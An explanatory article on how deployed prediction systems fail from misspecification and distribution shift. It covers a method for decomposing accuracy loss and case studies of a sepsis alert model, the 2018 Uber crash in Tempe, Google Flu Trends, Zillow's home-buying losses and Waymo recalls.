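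Alerts still burden staff, who have to evaluate 21 to 35 of them, depending on the site, to catch one case that begins within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce their number, but only a small share of those left would be correct.

The old version ran silently in the background on the same patients, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one did better at every site. Wong and colleagues suggest reasons other than the model family for the old version's poor results, including its comparison with nonclinical labels and its use of antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so this input can improve the score without giving an earlier warning. The new version addressed these concerns, and the hospitals adjusted it to local data. The comparison shows the effect of all the changes together, so it doesn't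 establish that logistic regression was too small a family. Isolating the effect of the model family would require fitting both kinds of model to the same records, with the same inputs and the same definition of sepsis.

### Splitting a fall in accuracy

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a fall in accuracy into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. Let P be the training distribution and Q the distribution in use. R_P(x) is the model's average loss at input x under the training relation, and R_Q(x) is its average loss there under the relation in use. One can compare these two only at inputs that occur in both distributions. The method therefore introduces a third, shared distribution S over the inputs, with density proportional to

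p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

which is high only where both densities are high. The increase in average loss is then

[E_S(R_P) − E_P(R_P)] + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + [E_Q(R_Q) − E_S(R_Q)].

The first term is large if the inputs in deployment include more of the familiar cases that the model already found hard. The second term measures the effect of a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, with the inputs held fixed. The last term is large if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

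Nobody can draw data from S directly, so the analyst weights the data from P and Q to imitate it:

1. Train a classifier to tell training inputs from inputs in use.
2. Weight each training example by the estimated probability that its input came from use.
3. Weight each example from use by the estimated probability that its input came from training.
4. Calculate the weighted average losses and subtract them in the order above.

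These weights assume equal numbers of examples from both sources, but a simple correction handles unequal numbers. The method needs outcomes from the new population, but often far fewer than training a new model would.

Cai and colleagues tested it on US census data, with a model that predicted whether a person was employed. They built in the causes themselves, so they could check the answers. The last three columns give the loss of accuracy in percentage points, with standard errors of about 0.3 to 1 point.

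| Training data | Data in use | Familiar but harder inputs | Changed relation | Rare or new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education | Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| People aged 25 or younger | General population | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people aged 25 or younger | General population | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the model's accuracy fell from 70% to 61%, mostly because of the changed relation. This looked like a concept shift, but the cause was an omitted variable, education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland than in West Virginia. When the team added education and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. An analyst could tell from the numbers alone that the relation had changed, but would need some knowledge of employment to think of education.

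In the last row, weighting the training data to resemble the general population raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Yet most of the loss is in the column for rare or new inputs, which seems to call for new data. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that how the method divides the loss between its two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

Whether a shift counts as covariate shift (changed inputs) or concept shift (a changed relation between inputs and labels) also depends on the features that describe the inputs. In a test on satellite images, the team applied the method to the features inside two networks. An ordinary network lost 7.4 points of accuracy on later images from a different mix of regions, and the method attributed all of the loss to changed inputs. A second network, trained so that its features would look alike for old and new images, lost 7.0 points on the same images, and the method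 attributed 5.3 of those points to a changed relation.

Neither category identifies misspecification. Suppose the inputs for the line y = x − 1/6 move from [0, 1] to [0.5, 1.5], while the true curve remains y = x². The shared distribution is uniform on [0.5, 1], where the line's average squared error is 1/180, the same as in training. The error on the inputs in use is 0.151, so the method attributes the whole increase to new inputs. It does the same for a second model, x² + 2 max(0, x − 1), whose family contains the parabola and whose error in use is 0.167. Fitting to outcomes from the new range would remove all of the second model's error but only part of the line's.

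### What monitoring can detect

Operators can also track a model's errors over time. Cai and colleagues wrote in 2023 that even the most advanced industrial monitoring systems could detect a loss of performance but not attribute it to a cause. Recent records from hospitals and robotaxis show two reasons attribution is difficult.

A model can change the outcomes that people use to judge it. In the 2026 sepsis study, researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if organ dysfunction occurred around the time of a suspected infection, which they inferred from orders for cultures and antibiotics. Suppose an alert goes off for 100 patients, 20 of whom have sepsis. If it leads doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 10 others whose organs are failing for another reason, the records will show 30 cases and the model will look more accurate than it is. If early antibiotics instead prevent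 organ dysfunction in 5 of the 20, the records will show 15 cases and the model will look less accurate than it is.

Wong and colleagues say there is no standard solution to this kind of drift. They were somewhat reassured that sepsis rates had not changed since the new version was introduced, and that the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. Running both versions without showing the alerts to staff would have been a cleaner test, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

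The second difficulty is that errors can increase because the model has changed while the world has not. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes such a case in the company's driverless taxis. The cars had long had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it and drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

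Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and its field monitoring found the first known event on September 22. In October, engineers investigating a higher rate of such events traced them to the new predictions. Waymo installed a fix between November 5 and 17. By then the cars had received 12 citations, but there had been no collisions. The monitoring detected the problem, but someone who saw only the increase might have looked for a change in how buses behaved.

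Monitoring for change also misses errors that have been present since a model was deployed, because they are part of the baseline and the error rate stays stable. The line fitted to the parabola would pass a drift test indefinitely as long as its inputs stayed the same. To find such a fault, the operator needs an outside standard, such as a more flexible model or a measurement that the current model should be able to match.

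Case reports can fill part of this gap because they record what a system calculated and what people around it knew.

### A pedestrian outside a crosswalk

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, obtained the car's recorded data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains how the software predicted where objects would go.

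The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its class. It typically gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave an object classed as "other" no goal and treated it as standing still. A pedestrian near a crosswalk could have the goal of crossing, but a pedestrian elsewhere had no explicit goal. The software could still predict that such a person would cross if it had classified them as a pedestrian long enough to measure their movement.

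That last option was unavailable in Tempe because the software was also designed to discard an object's past positions whenever the object's classification changed.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two |
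| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, so it never predicted that she would walk across the road. Unlike the classifier with no label for foxes, it had a label for pedestrians, but it had no goal for a person crossing there. The model also treated an object's history as useful only while its label stayed the same, so the software discarded the history at each change. That history could have revealed the woman's movement whatever her label. The repeated label changes were also a sign that none of the available descriptions fitted.

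The car was traveling at 44 mph when it first detected her about 107 meters away, so it had enough time to stop. It needed about 41 meters to stop within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. By the time it calculated that she was in its path, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer stop within those limits. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this feature because it was worried about false alarms, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The operator received no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact.

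Uber had built both design choices into the software before the crash. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they had encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Uber knew about the hazard, since it trained operators for it, but it relied on them to deal with it and left the software without a suitable goal for such pedestrians.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. Phone records show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB listed Uber's poor oversight of operators and inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. An alert second operator might have prevented the death without any change to the software.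 Uber had also switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking during automated driving. The pedestrian had taken drugs that can impair judgment.

These explanations are compatible with misspecification, since the software created the danger and other safeguards failed to contain it. After the crash, Uber changed the software to include crossing as a possible goal for pedestrians outside crosswalks, keep an object's history when its label changed, and stop suppressing emergency braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But that version contained several changes, including better classification, so the simulation does not show which one would have been enough.

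### Searches that stopped tracking the flu

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated from web searches what share of visits to US doctors were for flu-like illness. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues tested 50 million common search terms against past figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and combined the best 45 (*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, 2009). They then fitted a straight line relating the log-odds that a search was about flu to the log-odds that a visit was for a flu-like illness.

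The model assumed that this line would not change, so a given volume of searches would always indicate the same amount of illness. Suppose that 1,000 searches in a million correspond to 2% of visits in an ordinary week. If alarming news then leads healthy people to add another 1,000, the estimate rises to roughly 4% although nobody else has fallen ill. An OOD detector would not flag the total of 2,000, because a severe flu season can also produce that many searches.

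Google Flu Trends' estimates first failed in 2009, when they were too low for the first wave of the H1N1 pandemic, which came in spring instead of winter. Google revised the model that year. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that its estimates were then too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. They suspected that changes to Google's search page, such as suggestions of related searches, had led people to search for flu terms more often. If they were right, Google helped to change the data-generating process after it had fitted the model.

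The model also had a weakness from the start, because with 50 million candidate terms and only 1,152 data points to match, some terms would follow the flu season by coincidence. The developers had removed terms about high-school basketball, which is also played in winter, but less obvious coincidental terms may have remained. Those terms would fail as soon as flu arrived in another season.

Public data could reveal the errors in Google Flu Trends, because the CDC published its own flu figures about two weeks later. Lazer and colleagues showed that a forecast from these delayed figures alone was more accurate than Google's estimates, and that combining the CDC figures with Google's estimates was more accurate still. Google revised the model again in 2013 and stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

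News coverage, changes to the search page and coincidental terms would all produce estimates that are wrong for weeks at a time. The first two are concept shifts, while the third is a failure to learn which terms track the illness itself. Outside researchers could not separate these causes because Google had not published the 45 terms. The repeated errors still show that search volume alone was not enough to determine the level of illness, and that Google could have corrected much of the error with data it already had.

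### Homes whose owners accepted the offer

Zillow, a US property website, began buying homes in 2018. It used statistical models to estimate what a home would sell for a few months later, made the owner an offer, renovated the home and resold it. The company announced on November 2, 2021, that it was closing the program. Its shareholder letter for the third quarter reported a write-down of $304 million on homes it had bought for more than it now expected to sell them for. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that home prices were far less predictable than the company had anticipated.

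Zillow bought homes on the assumption that it could forecast prices accurately enough to earn a small margin on each one. US home prices had risen unusually fast since the summer of 2020, and the increase slowed in the second half of 2021. A model that extrapolated the earlier rise would have led Zillow to offer too much. Both changes came after Zillow had started buying homes, although booms and slowdowns are normal in the housing market.

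Adverse selection is a rival explanation, and it would apply even in a steady market. Suppose Zillow's estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5%, and every owner knows their home's true value and accepts any offer that matches or exceeds it. If Zillow offers its full estimate, owners accept only when the estimate is too high, so Zillow overpays by an average of 4% for the homes it buys. If it offers 5% less than its estimates, the average overpayment falls to 2.6%, but the share of owners who accept falls from 50% to 16%.

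The error arises because Zillow's offers determine which homes it buys. A test on all homes would not reveal the problem, since the estimates are unbiased across that whole group. Real owners also value a quick and certain sale, and many do not know exactly what their home is worth, so the true effect is probably smaller.

Incentives and staffing may also explain part of Zillow's loss. A shareholder lawsuit alleged that managers had raised offers above what the models recommended to buy more homes. If so, part of the loss came from overruling the models. In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. When it stopped making new offers in October, it cited a renovation backlog and a shortage of workers. The longer a home waits for renovation, the more its price can change before it is sold, so a shortage of workers can turn a small forecasting error into a large loss.

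Zillow acted on the losses within weeks of the end of the quarter, once it had measured them. But a forecast of a resale price takes months to check, and the company kept buying homes at a record rate in the meantime. Its competitor Opendoor stayed in the home-buying business, so the 2021 slowdown alone did not force companies out of it. Outsiders cannot determine how much each cause contributed without Zillow's individual estimates, offers and resale prices.

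### Flood water that the car detected

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo taxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places this in San Antonio during severe weather. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on.

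An OOD detector would have added little, because the car had already recognized the hazard. The fault was in its response, which was to slow down when it should have stopped. The recall covers all 3,791 vehicles with the affected software and goes back to March 2022, so by Waymo's account the defect had been present for years. The April flood exposed it because the water was deep enough and the road fast enough.

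On the same day, Waymo used weather data and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive. Its safety board decided on a recall four days later. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May. Keeping the cars away from flood-prone roads avoids the condition under which the software fails but does not correct the software.

Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank. The software may have underestimated the depth of the water, a perception error that would call for better sensors or training data. Another possibility is that its engineers deliberately made it less likely to stop on fast roads, where a stationary car can be hit from behind. In that case, the error would be in how the software weighed that risk against the risk of driving into deep water, and the fix would be a different rule.

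A second recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), shows why the distinction matters. In six events in April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognized and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. According to the report, the software had failed to recognize the zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The later remedy addressed both problems and also made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, which helps even if the other two corrections fail.

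### From a mechanism to a rate

A good case report can establish that a failure mechanism is real. The second-by-second record from Tempe shows that the software lost an object's tracking history each time it changed the object's label, which an average error rate would not have revealed. Engineers can also use the record to check other systems for similar problems, such as predictions that depend on a label the software keeps revising.

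We cannot estimate from the same record how often this happens. That would require the number of times someone crossed in front of the car, which the NTSB's report does not give. The 50,000 drives along the route cannot be used instead, because nobody crossed in front of the car on most of them, probably. Waymo's form lists the share of vehicles with the flooding defect as 100%, since they all ran the affected software, but its chronology describes a single event. Neither figure is the chance that a car will drive into deep water it encounters.

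Even with the right denominator, one failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If cars had encountered 100 such floods and driven into one, the usual 95% interval for the rate would run from about 0.03% to 5.4%. That interval would also be misleading if someone had started counting because of the failure. Investigators write reports about crashes, recalls and large losses, but seldom about a wrong model that did no harm or a right one that failed by chance. Estimating how often misspecification causes failures would require a sample of deployed systems chosen before anyone knew which would fail.
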